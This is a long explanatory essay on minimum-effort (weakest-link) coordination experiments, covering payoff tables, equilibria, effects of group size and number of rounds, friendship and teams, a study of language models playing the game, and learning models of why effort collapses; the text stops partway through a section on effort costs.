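# Minimum-effort coordination experiments and what they predict for AI safety pledges

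## What is a minimum-effort game?

In a minimum-effort game, also called a weakest-link game, each player pays for their own effort, and everyone benefits according to the lowest effort in the group. Economists use it to study how a group can get stuck with a poor result that none of its members wanted.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link idea in 1983 with an imaginary island, Anarchia. As Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) retell it in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, the island is circular and each citizen owns a wedge running from the centre to the sea. Storms threaten to flood the land. There is no government, so each citizen decides alone how high to build the dike on their own stretch of coast. If the sea gets over the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, so everyone's protection depends on that dike. A citizen who builds higher than the lowest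 dike pays more but gets no extra protection.

Many ordinary situations look roughly like this. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, repeats some examples from the earlier literature: a convoy sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and one bad player can spoil an orchestra's performance. The game theorist Vincent Crawford gives a more everyday example, a faculty meeting that cannot start until the last member arrives. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for the others.

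Brooks also objects to the island example. If two people each own half of a square island, the more nervous owner can build a dike around their entire half, including the inland boundary. This dike costs more because it is three side-lengths long instead of two, but it keeps the owner dry whatever the neighbour does. The objection seems right about the island. It doesn't undermine the game, but it makes explicit the game's assumption that no player has a private way to escape the group's lowest effort.

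The second condition is that both owners want a high dike. If one owner cares little about floods and wants only a low dike, the other has no reason to build higher, and the dike stays low because the less worried owner prefers it that way. The standard laboratory game avoids this problem by giving every player the same payoff table.

### The payoff rule

The version that most experimenters use, or adapt, comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. All pick at the same time and without talking. Each then earns

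**payoff = b × (group minimum) − c × (own effort) + K**

The group minimum is the lowest number that anyone in the group picked. The benefit b is what each player gets for every step of the group minimum, the cost c is what a player pays for every step of their own effort, and K is a constant that keeps payoffs from going negative. Van Huyck and colleagues set b = 20, c = 10 and K = 60, in US cents, which gives this table:

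| Your effort | Group minimum 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You pick 7** | 130 | 110 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| **You pick 6** | – | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| **You pick 5** | – | – | 110 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| **You pick 4** | – | – | – | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| **You pick 3** | – | – | – | – | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| **You pick 2** | – | – | – | – | – | 80 | 60 |
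| **You pick 1** | – | – | – | – | – | – | 70 |

The dashes mark impossible cases, since the group minimum cannot be higher than your own number.

Three of the cells matter most. If everyone picks 7, each player earns 20 × 7 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 130. If everyone picks 1, each earns 20 − 10 + 60 = 70. If you pick 7 while one other person picks 1, you pay for seven steps of effort but get the benefit of only one, so you earn 20 − 70 + 60 = 10. Anyone else who picked 7 also gets 10, no matter how many of them there are, and the person who picked 1 gets 70.

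If that last person had picked 7 like the rest, they would have earned 130, which is 60 more than they did, and each of the others would have earned 120 more.

With this table, you lose fairly little by picking slightly above the group minimum. If you pick 7 and the lowest of the others is 6, you still earn 110. Caparrós and colleagues also ran a harsher version, which Feri and colleagues introduced in 2010. In that version, anyone whose effort is above the group minimum earns nothing, so a single 6 leaves everybody who picked 7 with nothing.

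Experimenters also raise or lower every payoff in the table by the same amount. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower, so the 10-cent payoff above became a 30-cent loss. This leaves the differences between cells unchanged, though subjects might feel differently about losing money than about earning little.

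### Seven equilibria, and one safe number

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In this game, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Suppose everyone has picked 4 and earns 100. If you alone go up to 5, the group minimum stays at 4 and you pay 10 for the extra step, so you earn 90. If you alone go down to 3, you save 10 on effort but lose 20 because the group minimum falls to 3, so you again earn 90. The same losses apply at every level, except that nobody can go above 7 or below 1. Going up alone costs c per step and going down alone costs b − c per step, so nobody gains by moving alone whenever b > c > 0.

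There are no other equilibria in which each player settles on a definite number. If the numbers differ, at least one player is above the minimum and would earn more by lowering their number to match it. A player who picks 5 when the minimum is 3 gets 70, but would have gotten 90 by picking 3.

The game has seven equilibria, which lie on the diagonal of the table and pay every player 130, 120, 110, 100, 90, 80 or 70. All the players rank them in the same order, so they have nothing to bargain over. The efficient equilibrium is the one where everyone picks 7. Its payoff of 130 is the largest in the table, so nobody has to give anything up to reach it. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, considers it obviously the right equilibrium for the group to coordinate on, and thinks a player needs no game theory to see this.

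Picking 7 is risky. The secure choice in a game is the one with the best worst-case payoff. Here the worst case is that someone else picks 1, and then a 7 earns 10, a 4 earns 40 and a 1 earns 70, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The secure choice is therefore 1. It earns 70 whatever the others pick, so a player who chooses it does not have to think about them.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of experiments on games like this one, point to the tension between the efficient equilibrium and the secure choice. They also note that "coordination failure" can mean either that players reach no equilibrium, with their numbers scattered, or that they settle on one that is worse for everyone than another available equilibrium. Van Huyck and colleagues used the term in the second sense, so a group in which everyone picks 1 counts as a coordination failure even though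 it has reached an equilibrium.

### Why it is not a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, which often comes to mind when a group does worse than it could, is the wrong comparison for a minimum-effort game. In the version in Crawford's lecture notes, *Economics 142* (2008), two players each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each gets −2. If both confess, each gets −5. If only one confesses, that player gets −1 and the other gets −10. Confessing is better whether the other player stays silent (−1 instead of −2) or confesses (−5 instead of −10). Both therefore confess and get −5, although each would get −2 if both stayed silent.

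In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting on people who cooperate. In the minimum-effort game, a player who chooses a lower number when everyone else chooses 7 lowers their own payoff from 130 to between 70 and 120. Weber also notes that the efficient outcome is an equilibrium, so the game lacks the incentive problem of the prisoner's dilemma.

If you are completely certain that the others will cooperate, a minimum-effort game is solved, because 7 is then your best choice by a clear margin. Nobody needs to threaten or punish a player who already believes that all the others will pick 7. The same certainty doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because you still do better by confessing.

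The game also differs from the textbook public good, where contributions add up and a person who gives nothing can free-ride on what others gave. A citizen of Anarchia who builds nothing floods their own land along with everyone else's. For this reason, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected less free-riding under the weakest-link rule than under the adding-up rule, and they found this in experiments where players moved in sequence.

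Strategic uncertainty stands in the way of the efficient equilibrium. Players know the rules and payoffs but not what the other players will choose. Experimenters usually announce the rules and payoffs publicly at the start. Crawford (1997) explains in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* that the aim is to get as close as a laboratory can to common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the rules and payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on. Even with this common knowledge, players can remain uncertain about each other's choices.

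Even if you know that everyone does best when all players pick 7, and you are confident that the others know it too, one of them might doubt the rest and pick a lower number to be safe. If you think that is likely, it makes sense for you to pick a lower number too, which is what that person feared others would do. Players can therefore end up picking low numbers even if none of them is selfish or confused.

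### How group size enters

The table and the seven equilibria are the same whether two people play or fifteen. But the risk of picking 7 depends on the number of players, and a small calculation shows how much.

Suppose each of the other players independently picks 7 with probability p and otherwise picks 1. In a group of n people, the chance that all n − 1 others pick 7 is q = pⁿ⁻¹. If you pick 7, you earn 130 with probability q and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10 + 120q. Picking 1 always earns you 70, so picking 7 is better on average only when 10 + 120q is more than 70, which happens when q is more than one half.

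Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, reaches a similar condition for a simpler game with two effort levels: a player should choose high effort only if it is more likely than not that all the others will. For two players, that means trusting one person slightly more than a coin toss. In larger groups the same condition asks for a great deal more trust in each person:

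| Group size | Smallest p at which 7 matches 1 | Chance that all others pick 7, if p = 0.9 | Average payoff from picking 7, if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 118 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 107 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 67 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 37 |

In the two right-hand columns, the level of trust stays fixed while the group grows. If each person is 90% likely to pick 7, which is quite reliable, then 7 is an excellent choice in a pair and a good one in a group of three. In a group of eight, it earns slightly less than the guaranteed 70, and in a group of fifteen, it earns about half as much.

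Hedging with a number in the middle does not help on these assumptions. Picking 4 earns 100 if all the others pick 7 and 40 if they do not. Both payoffs are halfway between those from picking 7 and picking 1, so picking 4 is never better than both of those choices.

The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs that Van Huyck and colleagues chose. In general, q has to exceed c/b, the cost of a step of effort divided by its benefit. If the cost is halved to 5, q only has to exceed a quarter, and the p required in a group of eight falls from 0.91 to 0.82. There are still seven equilibria, and 1 is still the secure choice, but 7 is a noticeably better bet than before.

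This calculation is an illustration, not a model of what subjects believe. Real subjects can expect any of seven numbers from one another, and presumably few of them work out powers of p. The calculation also covers a single round, so it ignores players who pick 7 now to encourage the others later. The result depends most on the assumption that players choose independently. People who read the same instructions in the same room may well reason alike, and if their choices are correlated, the risk grows more slowly with group size. In the extreme case where all the others are sure to pick the same number, a p just above 0.50 is enough to justify picking 7 in a group of any size.

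Still, the direction of the effect fits how people seem to see the game. Crawford observed in 1991 that most people seem to think the highest effort is a good bet in a small group but a bad one in a large group. He added that these beliefs are self-confirming. If people expect a large group to fail, it makes sense for them to choose low effort, and the group fails. Large groups in the laboratory nearly always converge to an effort of 1.

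## What do groups of different sizes do when they play it?

Two people who keep playing together usually reach the highest effort. Groups of eight or more almost always end at the lowest, often within a few rounds. Van Huyck and colleagues found this in a 1990 experiment, and later experimenters have repeated the experiment with other payoffs, longer games and different kinds of players.

### The 1990 experiment

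Van Huyck and colleagues ran seven sessions, each with one large group of 14 to 16 people who played ten rounds using the payoff table shown earlier. In that table, everyone earns 130 cents if all pick 7 and 70 cents if all pick 1.

The experimenters announced the rules and payoffs to everyone at the start and allowed no talking. After each round, as Crawford describes it, they announced the lowest number that anyone had picked. Players could work out their own earnings from that, but someone who chose 6 and heard that the minimum was 3 could not tell whether one person or most of the group had picked 3. In one variant, players saw more of each other's choices. Such information tends to help in games of this kind, but Devetag and Ortmann list this variant among the exceptions.

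The first round gave little sign of how badly the game would go. According to the figures Crawford uses to evaluate rival theories of the game, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. The seven groups had roughly a hundred players in total, so about two people chose 1, and at least five groups must have started with a minimum above 1.

Weber reports that after the third round, the minimum was 1 in all seven sessions. From then on, nobody could earn more than 70 cents a round. Players still picking high numbers earned much less, and they too drifted down towards 1.

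In hindsight, the people who opened with 7 made a poor bet. On the simple calculation given earlier, a player in a group of fifteen should pick 7 only if each of the others is about 95% likely to pick it too, and fewer than a third of players did. The players didn't know this beforehand, and most apparently expected the group to do better than the lowest outcome in the table.

### When extra effort costs nothing

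A second part of the experiment makes it unlikely that the subjects misread the table or didn't care enough about a few cents to think it through.

After the first ten rounds, van Huyck and colleagues gave some of the groups a new payoff table, in which effort above the group minimum cost nothing. This removed the risk of picking 7. If somebody else picks 1, you earn what they earn, and if everyone else picks 7, you earn the most by picking 7 too. A lower number never pays more, so you no longer have to guess what the others will do.

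Play quickly moved towards the efficient outcome. The experimenters then brought back the original payoff table for five more rounds, and effort fell to the lowest level again. Devetag and Ortmann count four sessions out of six in this part of the experiment.

The same people could coordinate on high numbers when these were free but could not keep it up when choosing them could cost money. The good rounds they had just played together evidently didn't settle their doubts about each other. A player who had seen the others pick 7 for free had learned little about what they would do once it could cost them 60 cents a round. Just one person in fifteen reasoning this way was enough to bring the minimum down.

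### Pairs who stay together and pairs who do not

Van Huyck and colleagues also had people play in pairs. When partners stayed the same in every round, 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7. Weber notes that Camerer and Knez later found the same thing with other pairs.

The experimenters also tried random matching, where each person got a new partner every round and learned only the minimum of their own pair. In the first round, 37% chose 7, not much more than in the large groups. Crawford describes choices that then converged very slowly, with little or no trend, so effort neither collapsed nor rose to 7.

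It makes sense that effort didn't collapse under random matching, because a cautious person lowers the payoff of only the one partner they meet. In a group of fifteen, the same person lowers everybody's payoff in every round. Crawford points out that a randomly matched player does best by choosing the median effort in the room (the middle choice when all are ranked), so the lowest effort barely matters.

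Fixed pairs raise their numbers over time, but random pairs don't. A plausible reason is that in a fixed pair, choosing a 7 that your partner doesn't match this round can still benefit you later, because your partner may take it as a signal and raise their number. Under random matching, whoever plays that partner next gets the benefit.

People seem to anticipate the effect of meeting the same partner repeatedly. Clark and Sefton tested this with a stag hunt, a game with two choices, risky high effort and safe low effort. According to Devetag and Ortmann, 60% of first-round choices were risky in fixed pairs, compared with 30% among players whose partners changed. Nobody had any experience yet, so the difference must come from what players expected repeated meetings to do.

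Even two people can do badly when partners change. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran a stag hunt in which the safe option paid 800 points whatever the partner did, while the risky option paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, coordination failure was widespread. This version is harder than the 1990 table, since you need to be more than 80% sure of your partner before the risky option is worth it, rather than 50%. Still, a small group is not enough on its own, and the fixed pairs of 1990 also played each other repeatedly.

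### From three players to sixteen

Other experimenters have filled in some of the sizes between a pair and a roomful. Weber collected results from several papers that used variants of the same seven-number game. He recorded the group minimum in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
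| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop comes between two players and three, although the game has the same equilibria at both sizes. In the fifth round, 32 of the 37 pairs were at 7. Of the 27 groups of three, only five were at 7, ten had fallen to 1, and twelve were in between.

These percentages rest on few groups. The row for six players comes from ten groups in a single paper, and only 14 groups had eight or more members. Each group counts as one observation because its members react to one another, so the hundred or so people in the 1990 sessions give only seven data points. If one large group in five could stay above the lowest effort, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing all 14 fall to it. The table therefore supports the claim that large groups nearly always fall to the lowest effort,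 but not quite that they always do.

Weber added five groups of twelve, which he ran as a comparison for another experiment. They played for twelve rounds, and the minimum fell to 1 in all five groups, though in one it was still 4 in the fourth round. In that round the most common choice across the five groups was 4, and only 3 of the 60 players chose 7. Weber used his lower-paying version of the table, but he considers the results for small and large groups similar under both versions.

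Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015) ran a larger test of group size in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*. They had 47 groups of three and 26 groups of six play ten rounds in Birmingham with the 1990 payoffs. The average group minimum over the ten rounds was about 5 in the groups of three and about 2.5 in the groups of six. Effort stayed roughly level in the groups of three and declined in the groups of six. Whether a group was all men, all women or mixed made no significant difference.

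Players in groups of three earned about 106 points a round on average. Players in groups of six earned about 74, only slightly more than the 70 they could have guaranteed themselves by choosing 1 every time. The groups of six did aim higher than the lowest effort, but some players chose more effort than their group's minimum, which wasted most of the gain from raising it.

Both sizes did better in Birmingham than in Weber's table, where the average fifth-round minimum is about 3.1 for groups of three and 1.3 for groups of six. Part of the difference may be that the Birmingham figures average all ten rounds, including the early ones. But effort in the Birmingham groups of three hardly changed between rounds, so this can't be the whole explanation. The subjects also differed, as did the exact payoffs in some of the older experiments. The ordering by size looks reliable, but the percentage for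 any one size probably depends heavily on the players and the payoffs.

Effort in large groups also doesn't fall under every rule. In 1991 the experimenters behind the original game had groups of nine play for payoffs that depended on the median choice instead of the lowest. Crawford reports that those groups settled at their first-round median rather than drifting down. Devetag and Ortmann warn against attributing the whole contrast to the change of rule, because the payoffs differed in other ways too. In the median game, a player's losses grew disproportionately with distance from the median.

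### Does more time help?

A player who keeps picking a high number gives up money now in the hope that the others will follow and raise the minimum later. This is more worthwhile when more rounds are left, and ten rounds is not many.

Berninghaus and Ehrhart tested the idea in 1998 with groups of eight. One group in six reached the efficient equilibrium when the game lasted 10 rounds, three in six with 30 rounds, and five in six with 90. These rates are high for groups of eight, since every group of that size in Weber's table was at 1.

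There are two reasons for caution. Berninghaus and Ehrhart kept the total money constant, so a round in the shortest game paid nine times as much as a round in the longest. Players in the long game may have experimented more because each experiment risked less money. The study also had only six groups per condition. If six of the twelve groups in the shortest and longest games were going to succeed regardless of the game's length, chance would split them at least this unevenly about 8% of the time.

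To separate the effects of time and money, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, had 78 groups of four in Copenhagen play either 10 or 50 rounds, for either low stakes or stakes five times as high. Neither the number of rounds nor the stakes made a difference. Three of the 38 groups in the short game ended at the efficient equilibrium, compared with 4 of the 40 in the long one. By stakes, 4 of the 36 groups with low stakes ended there, and 3 of the 42 with high stakes. They calculated that a sample of this size had a better than 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Berninghaus and Ehrhart found between 10 and 30 rounds.

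Players in the two experiments began in much the same way but then behaved differently. A group minimum can rise only if everyone at the minimum moves up. In the long games of Berninghaus and Ehrhart, players at the minimum were more willing to do this. In Copenhagen, players above the minimum lowered their effort to match it, whatever the horizon and the stakes. Very few of them later reported trying to raise their effort after the opening rounds. Low stakes did make people change their numbers more often, as the cheap-experiment explanation predicts, but these changes didn't lead the groups to better outcomes.

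After the short ten-round games, Gärtner and colleagues told the players that they would keep playing in new groups, reshuffled every ten rounds. Effort jumped at each restart and then sank again within a few rounds. It also jumped before the last ten rounds, even though the groups stayed the same that time. Players were apparently willing to try again, but they didn't keep it up once the old pattern returned.

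The Copenhagen study differs from the 1990 experiment in ways that could make high choices more or less likely. Its groups were half as large, which should make coordination easier. But its payoffs were less generous, so a player had to be about 67% sure that all the others would choose 7 before 7 had a higher expected payoff than 1, compared with 50% under the 1990 table. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also repeated a player's last choice automatically if the player did nothing. This may have kept some high numbers in place, though it can't explain why players who had chosen their group's lowest number switched to higher ones.

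A smaller experiment supports the Copenhagen result. In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2022), eight groups of four strangers played 50 rounds of a version with five effort levels and harsh payoffs. Six of the groups were stuck at the lowest effort by round 4, one by round 10 and the last by round 22.

In total, 48 groups had 50 rounds to play and showed very little sign that time helps, while most of the handful of 1998 groups with 90 rounds succeeded. The length of the game alone seems an unlikely explanation for the difference, because half of the 1998 groups with only 30 rounds also succeeded. Longer play may help under some conditions, but nobody has identified them yet, so it can't be relied on.

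### Friends, teams and language models

Nearly all of these experiments use groups of anonymous strangers. Members of groups outside the laboratory often know each other, and this matters a lot.

Gächter and colleagues asked each person they invited to bring three others, all of whom knew one another. In the main experiment they kept 47 of these groups together and split up the rest to make 18 groups of people who were not friends. Everyone played eight rounds. If all four players picked the highest effort of 5, each earned 240 points. If all picked 1, each earned 200, and a player who picked 5 when someone else picked 1 earned nothing. A player would need to be about 83% sure that the other three would all pick 5 before picking 5 was worth the risk.

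The experimenters also measured how close the members of each group felt. Each player considered the other three one at a time, chose which drawing of two overlapping circles best fitted their relationship, and rated how well the word "we" described the two of them. The drawings differed in how much the circles overlapped. The group's score, which the researchers call group cohesion, is the average of the lowest rating each member gave and runs from 1 to 7.

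By the last round, 16 of the 18 groups of non-friends had a minimum effort of 1. Groups with a cohesion score above 4 mostly did much better, and their average minimum did not decline over the eight rounds. Across all 65 groups, each additional point of cohesion was associated with a last-round minimum about half a step higher. An independent laboratory then ran a preregistered replication with 69 new groups and again found a positive relationship, of about 0.4 of a step per point.

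Friendship did not guarantee high effort. Cohesion accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the last-round minimum in the original experiment and less in the repetition. Gächter and colleagues call their results correlational, since close groups may differ from others in ways that no questionnaire picks up. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that playing well together makes people feel closer, by measuring closeness a week before the game in a further experiment. It predicted effort there too.

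They attribute the advantage to close friends expecting more of each other. Caring about each other's earnings seems to have played only a limited part. This fits the game, because a player who trusts the others to pick the highest number needs no generosity to pick it too.

Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter replaced individual players with teams, whose members had to agree on each number. The teams coordinated more efficiently than individuals did. Using teams also makes it harder to judge group size by counting people. Five teams of three have as many members as one of the large groups in the 1990 experiments, but they make only five choices.

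*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 openly available language models on a version of the game with ten players, five rounds and efforts from 0 to 10. Each player earned twice the group minimum minus their own effort, the same ratio of benefit to cost as in 1990. Play came near the efficient outcome 64% of the time, which made this the easiest of the six games in the study, whereas people in groups of ten would probably have ended near the lowest effort. The comparison is loose because the players in a simulation were presumably copies of a single model with near-identical instructions. With copies that reason alike, there is much less risk than with ten strangers that one player will choose a lower effort than the rest. The number of players had no clear effect, but Kumar and colleagues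 tried only a narrow range of group sizes.

### How common is coordination failure?

Devetag and Ortmann argue in their 2006 survey that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They open the survey with the opposing view of the economist Colin Camerer, who summed up the research in 2003 with the words "Coordination failure is common".

They don't dispute the 1990 result, and they list several experimenters who obtained it again, some with the original table and groups of 6 to 14, others with similar tables. But most of these repetitions were baselines in papers about something else. The experimenters first showed that groups fail in the plain game, then changed one feature and showed that groups fail less. The changes that worked include letting people talk, showing them each other's choices, lowering the cost of effort and starting with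 a small group.

The two sides therefore rely largely on different halves of the same papers. Camerer's sentence fits the baselines. On that reading, the normal case is the plain game, in which several strangers can't talk, see little beyond the minimum, and pay for every step above it. Devetag and Ortmann think this is an unusual situation that experimenters built on purpose. They take the normal case to be a group whose members can talk, watch each other and meet again in slightly different circumstances, because that is how people mostly deal with each other.

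Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight people play 75 rounds of a stag hunt in changing pairs. The safe option's payoff varied from round to round, and the experimenters kept swapping the options' labels so that players couldn't just repeat their earlier choices. Even when the safe option paid more than half of the best possible payoff, people chose the risky one about 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% in the last ten. This suggests that people who face a family of similar problems may learn the general principle of going for the best outcome, which they don't learn from playing with the same payoff table ten times in a row.

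This is a good argument against the claim that people are bad at coordination in general, but it applies less well to minimum-effort games in large groups, because the stag hunt players only had to trust one person at a time. Some of the other evidence in the survey also comes from pairs.

A long list of remedies shows that groups can avoid coordination failure, but not how often real groups have those remedies when they need them. One of the remedies, more rounds at lower stakes, has since failed in Copenhagen.

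Camerer's side also has trouble explaining behavior outside the lab. Weber starts from the observation that large firms and communities often coordinate well, which would be very odd if the 1990 result carried over directly. One possible reply is that the firms that failed to coordinate no longer exist, so they aren't counted. Gärtner and colleagues also mention theories that trace bank runs and slow economic development to coordination failure, but these theories explain why large systems fail without estimating how often they do.

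Devetag and Ortmann admit that a survey like theirs can hardly settle the matter. They write that researchers would ideally first agree on which conditions matter most, and then use data about real situations to choose the values for their experiments. Macroeconomists do this routinely, but at the time of the survey hardly anyone studying coordination in the laboratory had tried it.

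## Why does effort fall to the lowest level?

In the 1990 sessions, hardly anyone opened with 1 and far more players opened with 7, yet every group had a minimum of 1 after three rounds. Economists have two main explanations. The first is that players learn from each round by moving towards the last minimum, and their disagreements about how far to move push it lower still. The second is that people make errors and don't always pick the number that pays best, and in a large group other people's errors make high effort unlikely to pay off.

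Both explanations start from the fact that people who face the same payoff table choose different numbers.

### The lowest of many choices

Suppose players' first choices follow a normal bell curve with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.5. The expected minimum is then about 4.7 for two players, 4.2 for three, 3.4 for eight and 2.9 for fifteen. These figures ignore the limits of the scale at 1 and 7.

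The average choice is 5.5 in both the pair and the larger group, so the larger group's members are no more pessimistic. Its lowest choice is usually lower because, with more people choosing, someone is more likely to choose an unusually low number.

The spread of the choices matters as much as their average. If the standard deviation were 0.75 instead of 1.5, the expected minimum for fifteen players would rise from 2.9 to 4.2. If everyone chose exactly 5.5, the minimum would be 5.5 in a group of any size.

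This explains why large groups start with a lower minimum. It doesn't yet explain why they keep falling.

### Moving towards the minimum

Crawford built a model of how players respond to each minimum they hear. In Weber's simplified form, the rule is:

**next choice = (1 − β) × own last choice + β × last group minimum + random term**

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how far players move toward the minimum they just heard. If β is 0.25, a player who chose 6 and then heard that the minimum was 2 would move a quarter of the way down, to 5, before adding the random term. The result may not be a whole number, so the player rounds it to the nearest available effort.

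The random term averages zero and represents strategic uncertainty, because two players who hear the same minimum can draw different conclusions about what the others will do next. Its spread shrinks from round to round as players get better at predicting each other.

Moving only part of the way toward the last minimum can be reasonable, because players don't know what the next minimum will be. If they knew it, their best reply would be to match it. Crawford treats each choice as a player's current best estimate, which combines the latest minimum with what the player already believed.

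Suppose fifteen people have an average of 5.5 and a minimum of 2.9, and β is 0.25. If they all follow the rule without the random term, the average drops to about 4.85 in the next round, while the person at 2.9 stays there. The others keep moving closer until the group settles at 2.9, because the rule pulls people towards the minimum but can't lower the minimum itself. Crawford proves that, without fresh disagreement, the minimum would never change from its initial value.

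With the random term included, players can respond differently to the same minimum. After hearing that the minimum was 3, one player might think 5 is still worth trying, while another expects everybody to drop and picks 2. In a group of fifteen, somebody will probably choose below the old minimum, and everyone then adjusts towards the new one. Unusually high choices don't cancel this out, because only the lowest choice counts. In the 1990 large groups, according to Crawford, the minimum fell on 9 of the 13 occasions when it was not already at 1.

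The table below shows the expected minimum over several rounds, given the first choices from the earlier example, a β of 0.25, and a random term whose standard deviation shrinks by a tenth each round.

| Group size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 15 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

An entry of 1 means the calculation has reached the bottom of the scale. The group of fifteen gets there in round 3, about as fast as the real groups did. This match in timing is weak evidence, since the one-tenth is a guess. But with the same rule and the same starting beliefs, effort collapses in one group and falls slowly in another, and the only difference between them is the number of players.

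Crawford estimated the model from the 1990 data. In the large groups, the average starting point was 5.45 and β was 0.25. The expected minimum of fifteen normal draws is 1.74 standard deviations below their average, so in each round the average choice falls by 0.25 × 1.74 times the current standard deviation of choices. He thought the sum of these standard deviations over all rounds was very unlikely to be less than 10. If so, the total fall is at least 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 4.35, which takes the average from 5.45 down to 1.10 or lower.

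This estimate is a weaker test than it looks, because the parameters come from the same sessions the model is supposed to explain, and Crawford admits that the total spread is hard to estimate. But it does show that the mechanism is strong enough to move a group from a promising start to the lowest effort level.

The model also accounts for the randomly paired players in the 1990 experiment, whose choices showed little or no trend. A player who meets a new partner every round does best by matching the group's median effort. Unusually high and low choices shift the median equally, so effort does not drift up or down. These players also saw only their own pair's minimum, which is a poor guide to the median, and this may be why they took so long to converge.

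Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's reinforcement model, a simpler account of learning, fits the data less well. In it, players repeat whatever has paid well, without working out what they should have done. Crawford reports that this model adjusts about ten times too slowly for these games. Players seem to understand that choosing above the minimum wastes money, without having to learn it by trial and error.

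### Errors that cost little and errors that cost a lot

The other explanation comes from the economists Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Goeree and Holt summarise and test it in *An experimental study of costly coordination* (2005). They assume that people usually pick what pays more but sometimes make errors, and that people make an error less often when it would lose them more money.

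In the standard version, the chance that a player chooses a given effort is proportional to exp(expected payoff ÷ μ), where μ measures how prone to error people are. Players almost always pick the best option when μ is close to zero, and pick more or less at random when it is very large. In a logit equilibrium, which is one kind of quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow this formula, given everyone else's.

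Group size matters here for the same reason as in the earlier calculation about picking 7: a step of effort costs c for certain but brings the benefit b only if all the others are already higher. If each of them is higher with probability r, independently, the average gain from the step is

**b × rⁿ⁻¹ − c**

With the 1990 payoffs and an r of 0.8, the step gains an average of 6 cents in a pair but loses about 9 cents in a group of fifteen. Players in the large group therefore choose low numbers more often. This lowers r for everybody else, so high numbers pay even less on average.

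A function called the potential gives a quick way to see where this ends up:

**potential = b × (group minimum) − c × (sum of all players' efforts)**

If one player changes their effort, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, because the other players' effort costs stay the same. A change that improves a player's own payoff therefore also raises the potential. In a logit equilibrium, errors keep the players' choices somewhat scattered, but when errors are small, nearly all choices are close to the point where the potential is highest.

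Suppose everyone chooses the same effort x. The minimum is x and the sum of the efforts is nx, so the potential is

**bx − cnx = x(b − nc)**

If nc is less than b, the potential rises with x and is highest at the top of the scale. If nc is more than b, it is highest at the bottom. All seven equilibria remain in both cases, but the account now predicts one of them.

The potential does not measure how well the group does. In a group of fifteen with the 1990 payoffs, each step up that everyone takes together raises total earnings by 150 cents but lowers the potential by 130. The potential includes the benefit of a higher minimum once and the cost of effort fifteen times because it is based on the decisions of single players, each of whom ignores what a higher minimum is worth to the rest.

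With the 1990 values of b = 20 and c = 10, the potential for two players is zero at every common effort level, so the account favours no level over another. For three or more players, it favours the lowest.

The account correctly predicts what happened in the large groups, where nc was far from b. Goeree and Holt note that the 1990 sessions tested two rather extreme cases: nc was either more than seven times b or, when extra effort was free, zero. By the last round, over three-quarters of players chose the lowest effort when extra effort was costly, and 96% chose the highest when it was free. For random pairs, nc exactly equals b, and their choices showed no trend.

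The theory fits worse when people stay in the same group. Most fixed pairs went to 7, which a flat potential does not predict. Groups of three should fall to the lowest level, but only ten of the 27 in the table of group sizes had reached it by the fifth round, and the groups of three in Birmingham held an average minimum of about 5 for ten rounds.

### What happens when effort gets cheaper or dearer

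Changing the cost of effort, c, is a good way to test these ideas because the equilibria stay the same as long as c is above zero and below b. A theory based only on equilibria would predict no change in effort.

Goeree and Holt had students at the University of Virginia play in pairs for ten rounds, with a new random partner each time. Players could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions. Each player earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus a fixed share of their own effort. That share was a quarter in three of the sessions and three-quarters in the other three. The experimenters chose the range so that no round number such as 100 would stand out, and they gave no numerical examples that might suggest an answer.

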